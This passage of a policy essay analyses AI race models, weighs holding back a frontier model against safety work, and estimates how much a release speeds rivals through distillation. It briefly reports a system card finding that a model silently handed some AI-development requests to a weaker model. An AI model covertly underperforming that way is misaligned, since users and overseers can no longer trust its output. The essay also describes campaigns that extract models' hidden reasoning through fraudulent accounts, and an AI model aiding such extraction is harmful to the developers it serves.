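In the patent races described in the previous section, finishing does no harm. But a developer rushing to finish a dangerous AI model may skip the work that would have made it safe, and everyone then bears the damage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, and several later papers build on it.

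Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety *s*, it succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. A rival's success is therefore worth as much to a team as its own when *e* is 0, and no more than a disaster when *e* is 1.

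### The lead as a budget for safety

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a little less than *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays back as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

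The leader picks the highest safety that still wins, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

If full precautions take *S* months and the lead is *L* months, Δ is *L*/*S*. The leader can then do *L*/*e* months of safety work, and it needs a lead of *eS* months to take full precautions. Suppose full precautions would take the company in the January example 12 months. With an enmity of 1, its six-month lead allows half of that work and leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows all of it. The follower could still overtake by doing less than six months of safety work. It prefers to let the leader succeed safely, because overtaking would mean running more than a 50% risk of disaster.

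Each month that the follower gains uses up 1/*e* months of this budget. Catching a leader that has stopped can take much more or less time than the gap between release dates suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes, based on a forecasting group's scenario, that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. It takes this long because most of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and fewer of these are left to use as the gap closes. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months.

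Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's odds of winning are exp(*m* × the difference in scores), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. For two evenly matched rivals, this gives a safety of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, so a tie no longer drives safety to zero.

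The table shows the solutions to both versions for 12 months of full precautions and an enmity of 1. In the version with luck, *m* is 6, so a developer whose score is three months ahead wins 82% of the time.

| Lead | Leader's safety, no luck | Leader's safety, with luck | Risk of disaster, no luck | Risk of disaster, with luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 3 months | 25% | 44% | 75% | 63% |
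| 6 months | 50% | 58% | 50% | 52% |
| 12 months | 100% | 95% | 0% | 19% |

Luck makes a close race safer, because cutting corners on safety is less likely to change who wins, but it makes a long lead less safe, because a careless follower might win anyway.

In both versions the leader takes more care when it is further ahead, even without a promise to do so. A promise to wait only while far ahead therefore commits a company to something it already has reason to do. The main difference is that in the model safety declines gradually as the gap closes, whereas a clause like Anthropic's requires a full delay while the lead is significant and nothing afterwards.

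An unconditional promise would change more. Suppose the lead is three months, the enmity is 1 and there is no luck. Without the promise, the leader does three months of safety work, and the risk of disaster is 75%. If the leader has promised to do all 12 months whatever happens, the follower can win the race by doing just under nine, and the risk falls to about 25%. But two equally capable followers would undercut each other until neither took any precautions, which is the situation Anthropic describes when it defends making its promise conditional.

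### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. The table uses their formulas with *µ* set to 2, so the range of capabilities is twice the advantage from dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
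|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because each then has an even chance of winning without skimping on safety, and if it did skimp and won, it would face the added risk of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability skimps mainly when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. If all teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will also skimp when they are closely matched. Close matches are much more common than shared weakness. Two random teams are both in the bottom half of the capability range 25% of the time, but they are within half the range of each other 75% of the time.

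Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams then help, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when luck matters so little that small leads are decisive. In their main example, that happens above an *m* of about 6. Below that, the benefit of developers learning that they are far ahead or far behind outweighs the danger of them learning that they are close.

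Cases from the Cold War illustrate this. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If the true numbers had been public, the United States would have had less reason to hurry. Accurate information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and led it to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they were chosen to illustrate the theory and don't test it.

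The same reasoning applies to publishing measurements of unreleased AI models. A developer that falls a few months behind keeps most of its customers, which suggests that small leads aren't very decisive and that publishing would help. This could change if AI sped up its own development enough to make a short lead permanent. Publishing would then be most dangerous when a promise about automated AI research is supposed to apply.

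### When safety work speeds up the race

A company that withholds a model is supposed to use the time to make it safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that this can backfire. In the paper's game, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, losing the race lowers the loser's by *e*, and winning leaves the winner's unchanged.

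A simpler, one-time choice with the same payoffs shows the problem. Suppose the powerful version wins unless it causes a disaster, while the weaker version has a 5% chance of disaster and otherwise wins half the time. With an enmity of 0.3, the weaker version has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.475 × 0.3, or about 0.19, so a developer prefers the powerful version once its risk falls below about 19%. If safety researchers cut that risk from 20% to 15%, the developer switches to the powerful version, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. The research makes disaster less likely only if it gets the powerful version's risk below 5%.

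With an enmity of 0.6, the developer would use the powerful version at any risk below about 34%. It would therefore already be using that version at a risk of 20%, and the same research cuts the risk to 15%. Stafford and colleagues found this pattern in their full model too. Safety research is most likely to backfire when rivals are cautious enough to be holding something back, as a company that withholds a model for safety is. Half-finished safety work is therefore a poor reason to end a hold. Stafford and colleagues also suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results reduce the risk substantially.

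Other models predict a smaller loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on more capable models. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the companies speed up, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if they had kept the same speed, so about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

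Stafford and colleagues also question whether a long lead makes a race safer. A follower may be able to win only by deploying something it barely understands, but if it caught up, it could build an equally powerful version more safely. They found that a gap is riskier than a tie when enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology has a decent chance of winning. When enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak, the follower holds back and the gap is safer. This second case probably fits AI companies better than hostile states, since a company that is behind can stay in business without taking the risk, though one running out of money might take it anyway.

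### Pausing until the rival catches up

Fudenberg and Koh study a strategy that is the closest formal match to conditional withholding. The leader advances some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. The follower develops at full speed in the meantime. Once the firms are level, they can wait together for safety research and then advance at its pace.

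In the two-stage patent race, the follower's effort quadrupled once it drew level with a paused leader. Here the fear of disaster can keep both firms slow after the exit condition is met. Whether it does depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety research. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's. Safety research advances at speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. If the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

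| Hazard | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not a permanent slow pace |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or a slow pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | A slow pace, but not permanent racing by both |

The term 1 − *g* is the speed a firm gives up by keeping to the pace of safety research. The lower cutoff multiplies this term by the profit growth when both firms advance, and the upper cutoff multiplies it by the profit growth from a firm's own progress. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never slows.

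With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the hazard is equivalent to 0.9 and the leader starts slightly ahead. If the follower will slow down once it is level, the leader is better off waiting for it. If the follower will keep racing, a leader that slows down until the follower catches up, and then races, earns 0.3396, while one that races at once earns 0.3448. Trusting the wrong rival lowers the leader's payoff by only 1.5% in this example, but a company that looks only at profit would still race.

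In this model, faster safety research favours restraint, the opposite of the backfire that Stafford and colleagues describe. If *g* rises to three quarters, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because firms that keep pace with safety research now give up less speed. The leader never pauses if capability is already far ahead of safety, because safety would take too long to catch up. A promise to wait therefore has to take effect before the gap gets too large.

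Gan's simulation suggests that one company holding back alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe about a quarter as much as a common rule would. Three racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one company slows to the rule's pace, the others reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

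Rivals don't always slow down as they do here. When one of *N* equal companies slows slightly, Gan finds that its rivals also slow if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a company is worth without it, and otherwise speed up. With two companies the rival always slows, but with five the prize has to be more than 15 times a company's worth without it. None of these figures is a forecast, because the 75% comes from a scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. Each company also keeps the same research share throughout, so the simulation can't show what happens when a leader slows only while it is ahead.

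### When developers disagree about the risk

In most of these models, every developer has the same estimate of the danger, but real developers disagree about it. Gan cites estimates of catastrophic risk that range from 75%, for development at full speed, to medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers. A follower that thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to hold back, and a leader that knows this may see no point in waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, if the leader put the hazard at 0.9 and the follower put it at 0.3, the follower would keep racing after catching up, so the leader would do better to race now. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that a state that cares a lot about disaster takes fewer precautions when its rival cares less.

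Developers may not hold back even if they agree about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone doesn't affect the decision to go first. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each developer loses 1,000, and is worth 10 to whoever goes first if it succeeds. If the rival will certainly release anyway, going first gains a developer 9 on average, however large the disaster, because the risk of disaster is the same either way.

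But this depends heavily on the word "certainly". If waiting creates some chance that nobody releases, it reduces the expected loss of 100 by the same proportion. A chance of just over 9% makes waiting the better choice. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal to a leader that thinks it has even a little influence over its rival.

The safety budget shrinks, but doesn't disappear, if the follower thinks the risk is smaller than the leader does. If the follower believes the risk is only *k* times what the leader believes, the earlier calculation gives the leader time for *L*/*e* − *S*(1 − *k*)/*k* months of safety work, but never less than *L*, because even a follower that takes no precautions needs *L* months to catch up. With a six-month lead, 12 months of safety work to do and an enmity of 0.5, the leader has time for all 12 months if the follower agrees about the risk, nine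 if the follower thinks the risk is 80% as large, and six if the follower thinks it is two-thirds as large or less.

A leader can therefore use the time its lead provides whatever its rivals believe, but any additional time depends on their fear of disaster. Rivals' disagreement about the danger matters only if the safety work takes longer than the lead. In that case, the leader has to persuade them that the danger is real or finish with some of the work undone.

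Disagreement about the risk of disaster may also matter less for a common rule than for one company's restraint. When Gan lowers the risk from a full-speed race from 75% to 25%, the best common share of computing power for capability research rises from 0.06% to 0.72%, compared with 50% in the race. Two developers with those estimates could both support a drastic slowdown. The simulation is less informative about a developer that puts the risk at 5–10%, because below about 12% it can no longer reproduce the race it starts from.

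## Estimating what a product release teaches rivals

How long the leader has for safety work depends on how quickly a follower can catch up, and a release can help the follower catch up sooner. Once the company in the January example sells its model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs and may be able to read its reasoning. They can also measure what it does, copy the product built around it and use it in their own research. Holding back the model prevents all of this. Nobody has directly measured how much a release helps rivals, but economists have studied how quickly rivals learn from new products in older industries.

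### How fast older industries copied

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets reached competitors. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what a new product was and how it worked within about a year. If AI secrets spread that slowly, a release would pose little threat to a six-month lead.

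Making a copy takes longer than understanding the original. In 1981 Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the rest. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. But for about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the original time. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal.

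At the average ratio, a rival could do ten months of work in seven. But the imitators could use information from any source, so the 30% saving probably overstates what the product itself taught them. On the other hand, if innovators are faster than imitators to begin with, the ratio understates the help.

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research executives in 130 industries, who rated from 1 to 7 how well different methods protect a firm's innovations. For new products, lead time scored 5.4, patents 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. Secrecy scored higher for new manufacturing processes, at 4.3, because a firm can hide a process inside its factory but has to put a product into customers' hands. In 89 of 129 industries, the median answer was that a competitor would need one to three years to duplicate a major unpatented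 product, and in 25 it was less than a year.

By 1994 secrecy had become much more important. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 industrial laboratories and found that secrecy and lead time each protected just over half of product innovations. Patents came last among the main methods. Differences in the industries surveyed don't fully explain the change, because in 33 industries that appeared in both surveys, the number where secrecy ranked first or second for products rose from zero to 24.

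An AI developer sells access to its product while keeping its training data and methods hidden, so secrecy should protect it fairly well. But rivals can train their own models directly on the product's answers. This differs greatly from older industries, where a drug company could buy a rival's pills and work out what was in them, but couldn't use the pills themselves to manufacture its own.

### Who has been training on whose outputs

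Distillation is a normal technique for making small, cheap versions of a developer's own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a June letter to US senators. Anthropic raised its figures again in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

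| Accused developer | When | Exchanges with Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | Constantin |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | The Jerusalem Post |

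The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods. Either the traffic grew sharply over the summer or Anthropic had missed much of it in June. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, so an average account sent a request about every 100 seconds, day and night.

The campaigns also adapt quickly to new releases. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and released a new Claude model before it ended. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. The firms Mansfield studied took about a year to learn the details of a new product, whereas MiniMax began collecting data on this one within a day. Distillation also targets the strongest models. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only misuse case involving the company's Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit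 distillation.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but rivals have other ways to get the data. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers can stop direct attacks more easily than they can stop a rival from buying other people's conversations with the model. The more customers a model has, the more such conversations exist.

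China's commerce ministry called the American distillation allegations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson describing distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry made its response shortly before planned talks, after a joint advisory from several US agencies, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

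Distillation is common, but that doesn't explain the fake accounts. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter limits on their access to chips. Outsiders can't check most of its evidence, which is largely network addresses and account data. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. In their September 8 advisory, US agencies accused six Chinese firms, which makes the accusations harder to dismiss as one company's complaint. Even if every accusation is true, the volume of traffic shows how much the accused companies wanted the data but very little about how much it helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that none of the disclosures measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole.

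### What a student model learns

Experiments give a better idea of the benefit. In these, researchers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the models barely improved on tests of abilities that the training examples hadn't covered. They had learned ChatGPT's style far better than its knowledge, and the researchers concluded that imitators would gain more from a better underlying model.

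Later student models did better because they learned from the written-out work of reasoning models. The cleanest comparison comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its model R1. DeepSeek trained two versions of Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model. One version learned by practising on problems by itself, through reinforcement learning, while the other learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared, mostly with R1's help.

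| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student trained on the teacher's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same model after practising by itself | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

Learning from the teacher closed 78% of the remaining gap in maths, 66% in programming and 43% in science, but the student still trailed on every test. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond current limits might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

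A student model doesn't need much data to learn a skill if it already has the background. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-weight model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Its score on the same maths competition rose from 27% (8 of 30 problems) to 50% (15 problems). DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude could therefore have been more useful than MiniMax's 13 million, depending on what each company asked.

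These experiments probably overstate what a serious competitor gains. The students were much smaller than their teachers and had a lot to learn, while a follower six months behind the frontier already has a strong model of its own. The teachers' reasoning was also fully visible. But a follower can do more with a rival's model than imitate it. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers used it to generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Practising on such tasks could in principle take a student past its teacher.

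### Hiding the reasoning

A developer can make distillation less useful by hiding its model's reasoning. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small language models either on answers alone or on answers plus a larger model's explanations. On one test of logical inference, a model trained with explanations on one-eighth of the examples outperformed a model trained on answers alone with all of them. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the experiment shows why imitators want the reasoning as well as the answers.

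OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, and showed users a summary instead. Anthropic normally does the same, but hiding the reasoning does not fully protect it. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get its Gemini models to reveal their reasoning. Anthropic accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that distillers obtained some of Claude's actual reasoning. He puts the traffic Anthropic linked to distillation at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

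Hiding a model's reasoning makes its release less informative to rivals but doesn't fully prevent imitation. Imitators have to work harder for each useful example, and the reasoning they obtain may be something the model made up afterwards to fit its answer. Holding back the release gives better protection because rivals can't query the model at all.

### From o1 to R1

Rivals can also learn from a model without training on it. They can see what it does well, how long it thinks and what it costs, and work backwards to the methods that might have produced it. In the best-known case, OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on January 20, 2025. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8% on the maths competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1. Matching o1 overall took longer. On Epoch AI's index, described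 earlier, Chinese models reached its level roughly five to seven months after the December version.

OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 worked, but what it revealed was valuable to rivals. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and it showed that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. It also reported that o1 solved 74% of the maths problems, compared with 12% for its earlier model, GPT-4o. Competitors then knew roughly which method worked and how large the gain was, so in the terms of Choi's patent race, a doubtful project had become a fairly safe one.

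The training method DeepSeek describes for R1 doesn't depend on o1's outputs. Its researchers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, only by having it practise on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero's score on the maths competition rose from 16% to 71% without any examples of reasoning to copy. For R1 itself, they added a few thousand worked examples before the practice began. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, they said they had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs. But they acknowledged that it had learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. Сизов notes that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

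DeepSeek was also well prepared, having published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Moonshot described a similar approach the same week DeepSeek released R1. Both companies may have been reacting to o1, or may already have been close to matching it. I think the timing fits a mixture of the two, in which they learned from o1 which of their own ideas to pursue.

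Suppose a follower has five plausible methods, only one of which works, and needs two weeks to test each. If it tests them in random order, it finds the right one after six weeks on average. If the leader's model lets it rule out three of the wrong ones, the average falls to three weeks. The three weeks saved are the same however long the rest of the project takes. A follower that was already testing the right method saves no time.

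This kind of learning spreads much faster in AI than it used to elsewhere. Based on citations between scientific papers, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* estimates that the most common delay before one firm's science reached another was 3.3 years, and 4.8 years for technology. Some of the speed in AI comes from hints that rivals can get without a release. For example, OpenAI could have published o1's scores and kept the model to itself. Public access lets rivals check the claims and test the model on their own problems.

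### A product to copy and a tool to use

Competitors can learn from a release which features customers will pay for. The executives Levin surveyed rated reverse engineering at 4.8 as a way to learn about new products, just behind independent research at 5.0. A software company can copy the visible part of an AI product, such as the way a coding assistant edits files and asks for permission, in much less time than it takes to train a model. Copying may take sales from the leader, but it does little to shorten the lead, which depends on the underlying model, unless the follower spends the extra revenue on research.

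The follower's staff can also use the leader's model in their own work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, alleges that Chinese labs use American models "as tools to accelerate their own AI R&D", but gives no figure for the benefit. That benefit is how much Anthropic's newest model improves on the other tools the follower could have used, such as its own models, Anthropic's previous one or a third company's. The gains Anthropic's own researchers get from Claude are clearly large, but they don't measure that improvement.

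If the new model makes the follower's research 5% faster than the best alternative would, six months of work takes about 5.7 months, a saving of nine days. At 13%, the saving is three weeks. A model that could do most of a researcher's job, the kind Anthropic's lead clause covers, would have a much larger effect. Releasing one would give followers much of the advantage that made the leader's position unusual.

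Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid distillation. Restrictions on using a model for ordinary research are harder to enforce than a ban on distillation. A distiller sends huge numbers of similar requests, while an engineer at a rival company who asks for help with a program looks like any other customer.

### What followers would have done anyway

Followers also make progress without the leader's help, and there is good evidence that this accounts for most of their catching up. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which erased Anthropic's public lead in November 2026. As noted earlier, OpenAI must have had most of that model before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI might have learned something from earlier Claude models, but it learned nothing from Fable 5.2 that mattered to the result.

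Even Anthropic treats compute, meaning access to advanced chips, as the main constraint on Chinese developers. Anthropic's *2028* describes Chinese companies getting around US export controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. It cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, and that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that the US bars from sale to China. Anthropic also credits these companies with world-class researchers, and notes that distillation itself takes a lot of compute.

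This is slightly at odds with its February claim that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on distillation. Both can be true, since a follower short of chips has more reason to use a rival's outputs. But if outputs were a good substitute for computing power, a company that had collected 151 million of them should have caught up by now, and Chinese executives would complain less about chips.

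In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and thought it might reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the government cut off access to both the chips and the models. It didn't estimate what would happen if the government stopped only the distillation, so its forecast doesn't show how much each channel contributes. Anthropic also has a policy to promote, and its estimate assumes that the gap in computing power keeps widening.

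The older surveys support this, since Levin's executives rated independent research above reverse engineering. The two may be hard to separate, because a firm needs a capable research team to understand what it finds through reverse engineering. DeepSeek could act on the hints from o1's release within months because it already had a strong base model and a suitable algorithm.

### How much faster the gap closes

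The table below gives a rough estimate for a follower that would need six months to match the leader's model if the leader never released it. It assumes that customers can use the model but not download its weights, and that the developer hides the raw reasoning. Two of the six months go into the later stages of training, where the leader's outputs help most. All the figures are judgements based on the evidence above, and nobody has measured them.

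| What the release provides | Low estimate, months saved | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs to train on | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning that leaks despite being hidden | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Measured behaviour that narrows the search | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A product to copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A better research tool | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The high estimate for outputs assumes they replace 60% of the two months of later training, close to the average share of the gap that DeepSeek's student model closed. The central estimate assumes 25%, because a strong follower has less to learn and can't see most of the reasoning. The high estimate for narrowing the search comes from the example with five methods. The estimates for the research tool assume it speeds up the follower by 2%, 5% or 13%.

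The five channels are unlikely to all come out low, or all high, so a reasonable range for the total time saved is half a month to two months, with a best guess of 1.2. The release would let the follower catch up in 4 to 5.5 months instead of six, closing the gap about 10% to 50% faster, and most likely about 25%. Mansfield's average saving of 30% would give 4.2 months. That is near the fast end of this range, as expected, because his figure includes every source of information.

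Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average while American companies were releasing their models freely. If releases made catching up 25% faster, the gap without them would have been just under nine months. This rough estimate is well short of Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, so most of the difference would have to come from chips.

The estimate depends heavily on the follower. One that is only a few weeks behind has no time to collect data and train on it, so it gains almost nothing. A follower that the leader blocks gains less than one that can buy conversations from others. If the leader publishes its weights, the estimate doesn't apply, because followers have the model itself.

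These figures limit how much of its lead the company in the January example can protect by delaying a release. If the company releases the model immediately, the follower catches up after 4.8 months on the central estimate. If the company waits three months, the follower has three months of work left, which the release shortens to 2.4. The follower then catches up after 5.4 months, about 18 days later than with an immediate release.

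## Estimating what leaks and what is gained while a model stays inside

A company that keeps a model off the market still has its own staff using it, and often announces that it exists. Rivals can learn from this without prompting the model themselves, which shortens the company's lead. But the company's researchers can also extend the lead by using the model to build its successor. The lead survives a release hold only if this progress keeps up with what rivals gain from the leaks.

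### What announcements and papers give away

An announcement shows that someone has built a model with a certain ability. In Choi's patent race, such news encourages followers who doubted that current methods could succeed, but they don't learn from it how to do so. Safety documents can reveal more. One example is the system card, a long document of tests and disclosures that a developer publishes about a model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, according to the card for Claude Fable 5, the model would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker one. AI researchers noticed and complained, so competitors presumably read these documents closely too.

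Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a model called Model 2 that no outsider could use. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, data generation and autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights figures that a rival would want. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so it was not holding Model 2 back for safety. But the report gave competitors a rough idea of how far ahead Anthropic was.

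Anthropic limits these leaks by removing details of its training methods and partners from the risk reports it publishes. Its redactions to METR's assessment imply that it thinks knowledge of its research process would help rivals even without access to a model. Redactions also keep information from the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report called it plausible that AI was more than doubling the speed of Anthropic's research, while the public version put the speedup below a factor of two.

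OpenAI has published results from models it hadn't released. In September 2026, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It credited a "next-generation model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", working as roughly 10,000 agents at once. In October it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. By Mowshowitz's account, it had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Knowing how little prompting was used is useful to a rival, because it suggests that the model's ability doesn't depend on elaborate human guidance.

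The manuscripts are also model outputs, so rivals can train on them. There are nearly 1,000, about as many as the worked examples that raised a student model's maths score in the s1 experiment. But those examples were valuable because they included the reasoning, and a finished proof leaves most of that out, so rivals would probably gain little.

### Partners, staff, accidents and theft

A developer may let selected organisations use a model it is withholding, for instance to find security holes in their own software. These partners can then do on a small scale what customers could do after a release. Competitors can be hard to exclude because some are also major customers. Meta, which builds its own models, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). But the developer can watch a few dozen partners much more closely than millions of users,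 so large-scale distillation is unlikely.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. Executives in Levin's survey rated hiring a rival's researchers at about 4.1 out of 7 as a way to learn about new products, below reverse engineering at 4.8. Rivals cannot reverse engineer a model that is being held back, so hiring becomes relatively more important during a hold. Information can leak much faster this way than the year or more that Mansfield found, because a researcher who joins a rival today can describe last month's experiments, even if a contract forbids it.

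In the earlier example with five plausible training methods, a new employee who knows which one worked would cut the average search from six weeks to two. If such a person has a one-in-three chance of joining during a six-month hold, the expected saving is about nine days, or 0.3 months.

Accidental leaks mostly reveal news early that would have come out anyway. In March 2026, a leak revealed Claude Mythos before Anthropic had announced it. This gave rivals extra time to react, but they couldn't use the model.

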